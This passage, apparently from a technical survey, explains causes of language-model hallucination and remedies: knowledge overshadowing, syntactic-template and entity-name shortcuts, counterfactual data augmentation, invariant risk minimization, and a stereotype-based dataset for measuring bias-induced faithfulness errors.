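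Both groups connect the errors with generalisation. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the prediction error for the common statements, which falls as those statements become more numerous or their shared wording grows longer. A falling bound does not prove that the model overgeneralises to the rare statements. The 2024 study provides more direct evidence, as hallucination increased with stronger weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small so that a network generalises better. The smoothing predictor in Wang and colleagues' theorem similarly keeps the pattern but loses the exceptions.

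### Amplifying the overshadowed words

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), needs no further training. It hides words of the prompt in turn and compares the model's predictions with and without them. If hiding a word barely changes the predictions, the model may be neglecting it. CoDA then scores each candidate token y by

log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt with the word hidden),

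and chooses the highest. To keep the subtraction from promoting nonsense, it considers only tokens with at least 1% of the probability of the leading candidate. A separate rule handles tokens that are plausible only when the full prompt is present.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model gives Bengio a probability of 0.5 and an African researcher 0.2. With "African" hidden, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05. Bengio's score is log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, and the African researcher's is log(0.2/0.05), or 1.39, so CoDA picks the African researcher. Hiding a word is an intervention on the prompt, so CoDA requires no causal assumptions about the training data.

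Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B against greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. CoDA raised Llama's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on MemoTrap, a benchmark that includes requests to finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". It also raised Llama's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8% on NQ-Swap, where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. On synthetic statements built to produce overshadowing, Mistral's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. Asking for a chain of thought helped on NQ-Swap but slightly lowered accuracy on questions about the time of an event. Choosing the most consistent of several answers often made results worse, and repeated sampling helps little if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

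With CoDA, both models still failed on about half or more of the items in most of these tests. The method also works only if the model has learned the rarer fact. It can raise the probability of an African researcher the model learned about in training, but it can't recover the birthplace of a person who never appeared in the training data.

### Rare facts and tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' rival explanation attributes false answers to rare facts combined with tests that reward guessing, without requiring a misleading correlation. There is good evidence that rarity matters. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about nonexistent concepts, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. Its own results indicate that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones, which lends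 some support to Wang and colleagues' use of invented people as stand-ins for obscure real ones.

Rarity explains why a model doesn't know a fact, while correlation explains why it can be confident in a false answer. Without a correlation (ρ = 0), a well-calibrated model that guesses a birthday at random should give the date a low probability, so a confidence threshold can catch the error. When an unfamiliar person's surname is correlated with the fact, the fact is just as absent from the training data, but the model has a pattern to apply and makes the error with high confidence.

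Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize uncertain answers less, which they consider more useful than adding tests for hallucination. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth 2p − 1 points on average. Picking one of 100 cities at random loses 0.98 points on average, so a model should decline. A surname guess at ρ = 0.9 gains 0.80 points on average, so the model should still answer. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed nine points before the model should decline. A change in scoring would therefore discourage blind guesses but leave most of the confident, surname-based errors in place.

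Overshadowing causes a further group of errors, in which the training data include the right answer but the model gives a more common one. These errors do not contradict the result about repeated facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, because that result concerns how well a model could do in principle. Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing differs from rarity because even a fairly common fact can be overshadowed by a more common one. In their experiments, however, the overshadowed facts are always the less frequent ones, so the evidence that relative frequency matters is stronger than the evidence that absolute frequency does not.

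None of these explanations covers every hallucination. When a model miscounts letters in a word in the prompt, the error is not due to a missing fact, nor is it obviously due to a correlation between entities. A single error may also have several causes. For example, the benchmark question about Sarita Adve concerned a little-mentioned fact and invited an answer, and the model favoured an organisation typical of her profession.

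### Error rates in current models

Models have become much better at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its score runs from −100 to 100 and is based on right answers minus wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing. This is close to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. When the benchmark was introduced in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Easier questions don't explain the improvement, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original.

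The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate alone is little evidence of how much a model knows. On an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

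Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Together with its net score of 46, this implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon was therefore much better at declining to answer when it would have been wrong, although it got fewer questions right.

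These scores don't separate errors by cause. A model can reduce its hallucination rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, which removes blind guesses first. The surname experiment suggests that errors backed by a strong correlation would be slower to disappear. To find out whether such errors make up most of Carbon's remaining 5%, someone would have to repeat the comparison with questions matched for difficulty and sorted by how strongly the wrong answer is associated with the subject.

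## How sentence patterns act as shortcuts when the subject area changes

The wording of a request can mislead a model just as a surname can. Developers often create instruction data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests, by fitting existing questions and answers into sentence templates. If each subject area has its own templates, a model can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a certain kind of answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that this association sometimes overrides the meaning of the prompt.

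Syntactic templates are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. In one example, a trained model correctly answers "France" to this question, but it gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning.

A template is spuriously predictive of a subject area, or domain, if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

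P(template | domain) ≫ P(template).

FlanV2, a large collection of instruction data, shows how this happens. It pairs each source dataset with a fixed set of templates, so requests to judge the mood of a tweet use different templates from requests to summarise a news article. In the causal graph, the source dataset is a confounder with arrows to both the template and the kind of answer. Unlike the hospital boilerplate, though, the wording of a question normally shows what is being asked.

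### Wikipedia facts in vague sentences

To control the correlation, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements about 10,225 subjects from Wikipedia. The statements covered 17 relations, such as a place's country or a book's author, in four domains: locations, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own template. The sentences were deliberately vague because a word such as "located" would have revealed the domain.

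The models then had to complete sentences in several versions. For the relation between a place and its country, with Paris as the subject, they look like this:

| Version | Sentence to complete |
|---|---|
| Original | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
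| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |
| Cross-domain | Paris, in the most straightforward terms, evidently shares an established relationship with … |

The cross-domain sentence has the template that the training data used for genres of creative works. Shaib and colleagues tested each of the other five versions both with the subject's own template (in-domain) and with one from another domain. The table gives the share of correct answers, first in-domain and then cross-domain, for the models that had already had post-training:

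| Model size | Original | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the original wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the template came from another domain. Models without post-training lost about as much. Because the researchers themselves chose which templates to pair with which relations, the result is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the models to use sentence form as a cue.

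It is less clear whether relying on that cue was a mistake. None of the sentences states which relation it is about, so the template is the main clue to what the model should supply. When a sentence linked Catalonia with "its corresponding …", the expected answer was Spain, but the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "province". The template belonged to the relation "instance of", for which a category such as "province" is the right kind of answer. In another case the expected answer was London, but the model associated the United Kingdom with England. Shaib and colleagues offer these examples as preliminary evidence that the shortcut can cause hallucination, but neither answer is plainly false. A stronger test would name the relation in the sentence and check whether the model still followed the template.

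The disfluent sentences are also evidence against the idea that syntax alone triggers the answer. They keep the sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy on them was at most 24%, even in-domain. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore an example of something rare in the controlled experiment. Accuracy did hold up with antonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But in the antonym sentence above, "lack" and "detachment" cancel out, so the sentence still means that Paris and the missing name are connected. Other antonym sentences do reverse the meaning, such as one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object.

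### Testing finished models

Nobody outside the developers knows which templates were in a commercial model's training data, so Shaib and colleagues infer them from its answers. They combine each test item with every available template and count a template as in-domain for that item if the model answers correctly, and as cross-domain if it doesn't. They then replace words in the templates with synonyms and compare the two groups.

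They applied this to several tasks from FlanV2. Sentiment140 asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. E-SNLI is a test of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The accuracies with synonyms were:

| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
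|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that OLMo and the two OpenAI models rely on the correlation between syntax and domain. They attribute Llama's steadier results to memorised answers. They call the findings on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. Of the models in the table, only OLMo is known to have trained on it.

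Another problem is that sorting templates by whether the model answered correctly also partly sorts them by difficulty, which can produce a gap in accuracy by itself. Suppose half of all pairings of a tweet and a template are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, half are hard, with a 30% chance, and replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the difficulty. Among the pairings the model got right, 75% are easy, so its expected accuracy with synonyms is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Among those it got wrong, only 12.5% are easy, so its expected accuracy is 0.375. This gap is as large as OLMo's on the tweets, although nothing in the example connects templates with domains. Comparing templates from the same source dataset would show how much of the measured drop comes from differences in difficulty.

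Some of the groups were probably small as well, since Llama's in-domain scores on the four altered versions of the tweets are all multiples of one sixth, and GPT-4o-mini's are all multiples of one eighth. The controlled experiment on OLMo is therefore much better evidence for the shortcut than the results on commercial models.

### Finding spurious words by comparing corpora

Researchers worked on removing shortcuts from training before this experiment. Much of that work used BERT, an early and much smaller language model, fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for individual words that act as shortcuts. In one of their examples, a classifier treats "Spielberg" as a sign of praise, which is similar to the example of the director's name in the film reviews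 from two sites.

Their method has three steps. The first uses attention scores to find the words that matter most to the classifier. Rare words can score highly by accident, so the method subtracts a penalty:

score(t) = log I(t) − λ / log(1 + c(t)),

where I(t) is the word's share of the total attention, c(t) is the number of times it occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The second step repeats the calculation on a corpus from another domain and looks for words that matter in only one of the two. "Great" matters in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" matters only for films. This step roughly applies the principle that causal relations hold across environments. It also wrongly flags words such as "delicious", which is a real reason for a verdict but rarely appears in film reviews.

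The third step tries to recover those words by replacing each candidate with synonyms. If the classifier's accuracy changes, the word was probably a shortcut. For instance, changing "bread" to "loaf" in a complaint about a kitchen product changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Tianlu Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The share that the workers judged to be shortcuts rose with each step:

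| Corpus | Attention only | After comparing corpora | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

It was easier to find the shortcuts than to improve the classifiers by removing them. When the researchers masked the confirmed shortcuts and retrained, a classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews. One trained on film reviews rose from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen reviews but fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics. In a task that distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, masking during training cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9. The gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse at classifying women, for whom accuracy fell by 7.1 points, compared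 with 0.8 for men.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) measures how spurious a word is by comparing its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation before and after fine-tuning. Its method then limits how far fine-tuning can change the model, so that spurious words do not drift towards words that really express a verdict.

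### Rewriting texts to reverse the label

Another approach changes the data rather than searching for bad features. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to flip the verdicts of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The researchers then trained models on both the original and rewritten reviews.

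The effect on a spurious word follows from simple counting. Suppose "horror" appears in n₊ positive and n₋ negative reviews, and that the workers always leave it alone. Every positive review gains a negative twin that contains the word, and every negative review gains a positive one. In the combined data,

P(positive | horror) = (n₊ + n₋) / 2(n₊ + n₋) = ½,

so in a balanced dataset the word no longer predicts the verdict. The workers never have to identify "horror" as spurious. They only have to know which words express the verdict.

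A Bi-LSTM, a type of neural network, trained on 1,707 original reviews had an accuracy of 79.3% on original reviews but only 55.7% on rewritten ones. Adding rewritten reviews to the training data raised these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%. Much of the second gain could come from familiarity with the workers' editing style, since BERT could distinguish originals from rewrites 77% of the time. The results on other kinds of text are therefore more informative. Compared with training on an equal number of original reviews, training on the combined data raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Across five types of classifier and these three sources, the combined data lowered accuracy in only one case, by less than a percentage point.

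The method did worse in natural language inference. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, cite an earlier experiment in which rewritten examples did not improve out-of-distribution accuracy on this task. They attribute this to each rewrite changing only some of the features that determine the answer. For example, the premise might be that a lady is standing near her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the workers change only verbs, "two" appears equally often with both labels, like "horror" in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it. Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that workers do choose different edits. When two people rewrote the same film review, the positions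 they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average.

Joshi and He prove this for a linear model. An example with label y = ±1 has robust features x_r, with average yμ_r, and spurious features x_s, with average yμ_s. Ordinary least squares puts weight on both. If the rewrites shift all the robust features by −2yμ_r, which gives them the opposite label's average, the spurious features become uncorrelated with the label and their weight falls to zero. But if the rewrites shift only some of the robust features, the weight on the unshifted ones also falls to zero.

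The loss from partial rewriting can exceed the gain, leaving the model worse than one trained on the uncorrected data. Suppose μ_r and μ_s have length 1, all the noise has variance 1, and the workers edit features that make up a quarter of the squared length of μ_r. On new data in which the spurious features are pure noise, the average squared distance from the ideal predictor's output is 0.30 with the rewrites and 0.17 without them.

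Joshi and He found the same pattern in experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text. They sorted the rewrites by type and trained models on equal amounts of data. A model trained on rewrites with inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that type. It scored only 55.0% on rewrites that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on ordinary examples. Including more types of rewrite, without adding training data, improved accuracy on MNLI, a dataset from different sources.

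Rewriting can also introduce new shortcuts. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction, so the rewritten data strengthened an existing correlation between negation and contradiction. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on test examples that contained a negation but no contradiction. The workers had in effect become a new confounder, because their habits influenced both the wording and the label.

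One response has been to make the rewrites more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to generate counterfactuals that stay similar to the original but can change more than a few words. For sentiment classification, these improved accuracy on both familiar and out-of-distribution data, and in some settings they worked better than rewrites by people. Joshi and He suggest a related procedure for inference tasks, in which a model fills in different masked parts of a sentence and people then label the results.

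### Invariant risk minimization

The methods so far need a person or a procedure to identify which words matter. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes a training objective intended to learn which features are reliable from data collected in several environments. In its example, a classifier learns to recognise cows by green pasture and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs are on grass and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable cue. Pooling and shuffling the photographs would discard this information.

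The method splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Let Rᵉ be the average error, or risk, in environment e. The objective is

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min_v Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions. The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features in Φ. Including grass in Φ would break the constraint, because its best weight differs between the two sets of photographs.

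Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment at each step of training. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there, and the objective adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and invariance.

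Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does because it is a nearly exact copy of Y, but its best weight when both variables are used, σ²/(σ² + 1), changes with the environment. Least squares on the pooled data gives the prediction X₁/16 + 15X₂/16. This prediction has a gradient penalty of about 0.34 in each environment, while the causal rule, Y ≈ X₁, has a penalty of exactly zero.

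| Predictor | Average squared error in training | Squared error if X₂ becomes unrelated noise of the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.94 | 55 |
| Causal rule | 15 | 15 |

The causal rule is safer, but it is much less accurate as long as X₂ remains reliable. A developer would have to expect a serious shift before choosing it.

Two of the four researchers behind the method later tested it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared nine training algorithms on seven image datasets and trained 45,900 networks. With a modern network and standard image augmentation, ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the best results in the literature. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it averaged 67.5% accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani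 and Lopez-Paz suspected that many published gains reflected differences in how researchers tuned their algorithms.

Tuning is also difficult in principle, because the natural way to choose λ is to check accuracy on the new distribution, which is unavailable by definition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for making such choices is incomplete. Their study covers only images, so it doesn't settle how the method performs on text, but it does mean that an improvement over a poorly tuned baseline is weak evidence for any of these remedies.

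### Scale, reasoning and sentence templates

Better pretraining can make models rely less on some shortcuts. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, BERT lost 5 points on rewritten film reviews, while the Bi-LSTM lost 24. Better pretraining can also make training on rewritten examples redundant or harmful. Joshi and He found that training on rewritten inference examples changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa apparently learned more from varied ordinary examples than from a narrow set of edits.

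Increasing model size didn't remove the template shortcut in OLMo 2. The largest model handled in-domain paraphrases much better than the smallest (84% versus 53%), but it lost slightly more accuracy when the original wording came with a template from another domain. All three sizes learned from the same fine-tuning data, in which every relation had exactly one template, so there was no more evidence for the larger models than for the smaller ones that the template is irrelevant.

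The same lack of variation would make most older remedies ineffective. A search for spurious words can't easily find a template, because no single word is responsible for it. Rewriting answers while keeping each template in its own domain leaves the correlation between template and domain in place. Invariant risk minimization needs environments in which that correlation varies, and here it never does.

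Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each domain. Developers who fill templates automatically could go further and assign the templates at random across tasks wherever the wording still makes sense. This intervention on the training data removes the causal arrow from source dataset to template and, unlike rewriting by crowd workers, costs almost nothing. Shaib and colleagues did not train a model on such data or test reasoning models, which might avoid the shortcut by rephrasing a question before answering it.

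## How names and social attributes override the text

A familiar name can mislead a model just as a sentence template can. When asked whether Bill Gates was a founder of Microsoft or a visitor in the context of the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", GPT-3.5 answered "founder". *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate entity bias, in which a model answers from what it associates with a name and neglects the passage. *Causal Intervention for Mitigating Name Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar overuse of names.

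Gates did found Microsoft, so the answer is factually true. It is still a faithfulness hallucination, because the question was about the passage, which describes only a visit.

### The causal graph of entity bias

Let X be the text, E the names in it and Y the answer. In Wang and colleagues' graph, both X and E have arrows to Y. The arrow between X and E may point either way, since a writer can start with a person and then describe them, or start with a story and choose people to fit. As with surnames and birthplaces, observed data cannot settle the direction:

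P(E) P(X | E) P(Y | X, E) = P(X) P(E | X) P(Y | X, E).

Names are confounders if E influences X and mediators if X influences E. Wang and colleagues propose back-door adjustment without separating the two cases:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_E P(Y | X, E) P(E).

As a made-up example, suppose a model reads "… went to … Building 99" and gives "founder" a probability of 0.7 when the names are Gates and Microsoft, 0.1 when they are Steve Jobs and Google, and 0.1 when they are Jeff Bezos and Meta. If the three pairs are equally common, averaging over them gives "founder" an adjusted probability of 0.3, so the prediction becomes "visitor".

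The formula is correct only if names are confounders. If they are mediators and nothing else confounds X and Y, there is no back-door path and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X). The sum instead gives the effect of the context when names are drawn independently of it, which a developer may well want to know. X must also mean the text without its names. Otherwise X determines E, and no data could show how the same text reads with other names.

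Earlier methods tried to remove the influence of names by masking or replacing them, or by hiding the context to find out what the names alone would predict. Masking discards useful information, and a model's predictions from bare names are unreliable. Wang and colleagues therefore add a variable M for the input layer, meaning either the prompt or the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. Both X and E affect Y only through M, so

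P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_M P(Y | M) P(M | do(X)), where P(M | do(X)) = Σ_E P(M | X, E) P(E).

The model computes P(Y | M) when it runs as usual, so the intervention only has to estimate P(M | X, E). This is easier than estimating P(Y | X, E) because it doesn't require running the later layers.

This adjustment creates a different predictor, one with less information about whose name is in the text. It does not correct a mistaken estimate of how the model behaves, because nothing confounds the prompt with the output once the model is trained. Wang and colleagues also average over similar names, although P(E) would require averaging over all names. They do this to keep the type of entity, which a model needs to tell "born in city" from "born in country".

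### Neighbouring names during training

For models with accessible weights, the method finds the k embeddings nearest to the original one. Together with the original, these define a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages

m = w₀e₀ + w₁e₁ + … + w_k e_k, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.

During training, a random point from the hull replaces the original embedding. When the model is in use, the centre of the hull replaces it.

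In a simplified example, embeddings might have only two coordinates, one for being a person and one for a connection with Microsoft. If Gates is at (1, 0.8) and three other executives are at (1, 0), the centre of the four is (1, 0.2). The centre preserves the information that the text is about a person but loses most of the connection with Microsoft.

This procedure only approximates the formula, for two reasons. First, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so feeding in an average embedding doesn't generally give the average of the outputs, although training on random points from the hull may narrow the difference. Second, the networks in the experiments have embeddings for tokens rather than for whole entities, so the method alters each token of a name separately, and the nearest neighbours of "Gates" may not be parts of other executives' names.

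Wang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa on relation extraction, which means identifying how two named entities in a sentence are related, and with SpanBERT on reading comprehension. The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests used texts with replaced names. The relation extraction score is F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. The reading comprehension score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

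| Training method | Relations, familiar data | Relations, OOD | Reading, familiar data | Reading, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masking names | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Substituting random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Neighbouring embeddings | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

On out-of-distribution data, the method improves on ordinary training by 5.7 points in relation extraction and 9.1 in reading comprehension, but it does slightly worse on familiar data. Simple substitution accounts for much of the improvement. In reading comprehension, applying the method to training texts whose answers had already been replaced added only 1.4 points to what substitution achieved. That is less than the standard deviation of 1.5 points across three runs of the substitution method. The 2.2-point advantage in relation extraction is clearer,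 since the standard deviations there are only 0.3.

Giving ordinary RoBERTa the type of each entity, such as person or city, raised its out-of-distribution score in relation extraction from 62.3 to 68.9, slightly above the causal method's score without types. Using types and the causal method together gave 71.8. The neighbours used in the causal method therefore add information that coarse types lack, but a developer who already has type labels gains about 3 points from the method rather than 6.

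Scores on familiar data generally fell as the number of neighbours, k, grew, because the centre of the hull moved away from the original name. OOD scores were best at an intermediate k, since too few neighbours left the bias in place and too many removed useful information. All these OOD tests replaced names, which is the kind of shift the method prepares for, so they give no evidence of how it handles a new subject area or writing style.

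### Neighbouring names in the prompt

The same idea works without access to the weights, because the prompt is itself an input layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace each relevant name with a placeholder, such as "subject_entity".
2. Ask the model for two entities similar to the original.
3. Define the placeholder as any one of the three, in shuffled order.
4. Put the definitions before the altered passage and ask the question.

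In the Gates example, the prompt defines the subject as any of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Steve Jobs, and the object as any of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Of the nine possible pairs, only Gates and Microsoft match a founder with his company. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 now answered "visitor".

For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues used data that set the passage against the model's memory. In relation extraction, the two entities appeared in a context taken from a different example with another relation. In reading comprehension, another entity of the same type replaced the correct answer in the passage, and the questions were ones that the model had answered correctly from the original. The memorisation ratio measures how often the model keeps to the old answer:

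MR = P_o / (P_o + P_s),

where P_o is the probability of the original answer and P_s that of the answer in the altered passage.

One rival prompt attributed the passage to a speaker called Bob and asked for Bob's opinion, to make clear that the question was about the text. Without further task instructions, the placeholder method beat the best rival by 20.5 points in reading comprehension and lowered the memorisation ratio by 17.6 points in relation extraction. The method led in every setting, and these were the largest gains reported. The model was text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models.

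Shuffling was important because when the original subject and object had the same position in their two lists, the model could match them up again and the memorisation ratio rose significantly. The method still worked when the lists left out the original names.

### When the answer depends on the name

A name can carry true information that the answer needs, so removing it can hurt performance as well as reduce bias. When Wang and colleagues replaced entity names with undefined placeholders, the memorisation ratio fell to zero, but the F1 score for relation extraction also fell from 71.8 to 37.9.

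Neighbours help only if they share the properties the question depends on. Suppose a passage reports a flood in Paris and a reader asks which country's government will pay for repairs. The answer is still France if the prompt defines the city as Paris, Lyon or Marseille, but the question has no answer if the prompt defines it as Paris, London or Rome. In a causal graph, the choice of neighbours is an assumption about which properties of a name are non-causal factors. When neighbours are chosen automatically, by embedding distance or from the model's own list of similar entities, the choice does not depend on the question. The method suits relation extraction, which usually needs only the type of each entity, much better than it suits questions that combine a passage with background knowledge.

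A model can also be right to rely on its memory over the passage, since a passage can be false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares experiments with seemingly conflicting results on whether models follow memory or the text. In a 2021 experiment that swapped the names in a passage, models kept to the memorised answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment that supplied fluent counter-evidence, they followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Swapping a name can leave the rest of a passage inconsistent with the new name, so tests like those Wang and colleagues used may overstate how often a model would ignore a coherent document.

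Newer models can err in the opposite direction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that call for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. Hiding the names would not help here, because it would weaken the knowledge the model needed to reject the false passage.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that context was also less persuasive for facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this property predicted persuasion better than the fact's popularity did. This is a problem for developers, who often supply documents because a fact has changed. Intervening deeper inside the network is difficult too. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports evidence that components favouring memory and components favouring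 context can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

### Stereotypes and the Bias Intervention Dataset

A word that identifies someone's social group can compete with the text, just as a famous name can. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, using three versions of each passage. The pro-stereotype version agrees with a common prejudice, the anti-stereotype version contradicts it, and the neutral version gives both main characters the same social attribute.

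In one passage, two neighbours, Person A and Person B, have received distressing news. Person A has to keep Person B calm to prevent her from becoming agitated and breaking a coffee table. The question is who reacted violently, and the expected answer is Person B. In the anti-stereotype version, Person A has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and Person B has wavy hair. Swapping these descriptions would make the passage pro-stereotype, because the expected answer would then match the prejudice that people with PTSD are violent.

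In the causal graph, B is the bias state of a text and H is 1 if the model hallucinates and 0 if it doesn't. Confounders Z, such as irrelevant details, word frequencies and the position of the key information, may affect both. An edit to the text counts as a valid intervention on B only if it meets three criteria:

- Effectiveness: the new text must clearly have the intended bias state.
- Precision: nothing else that could affect hallucination may change.
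- Consistency: all versions must involve the same amount of editing.

The Individual Causal Effect (ICE) compares a model's errors on two versions of one passage:

ICE = H | do(B = pro) − H | do(B = anti).

The value is −1 if the model fails only on the anti-stereotype version, 1 if it fails only on the pro-stereotype version, and 0 if it fails on both or neither. The researchers used greedy decoding to keep random sampling from adding differences.

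The Bias Intervention Dataset contains more than 11,000 entries on gender, religion, age, disability and socioeconomic status. Zhang and colleagues wrote its templates by hand, taking scenarios from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Each question offers four people as possible answers: two with social attributes and two bystanders.

### Effects by model and direction

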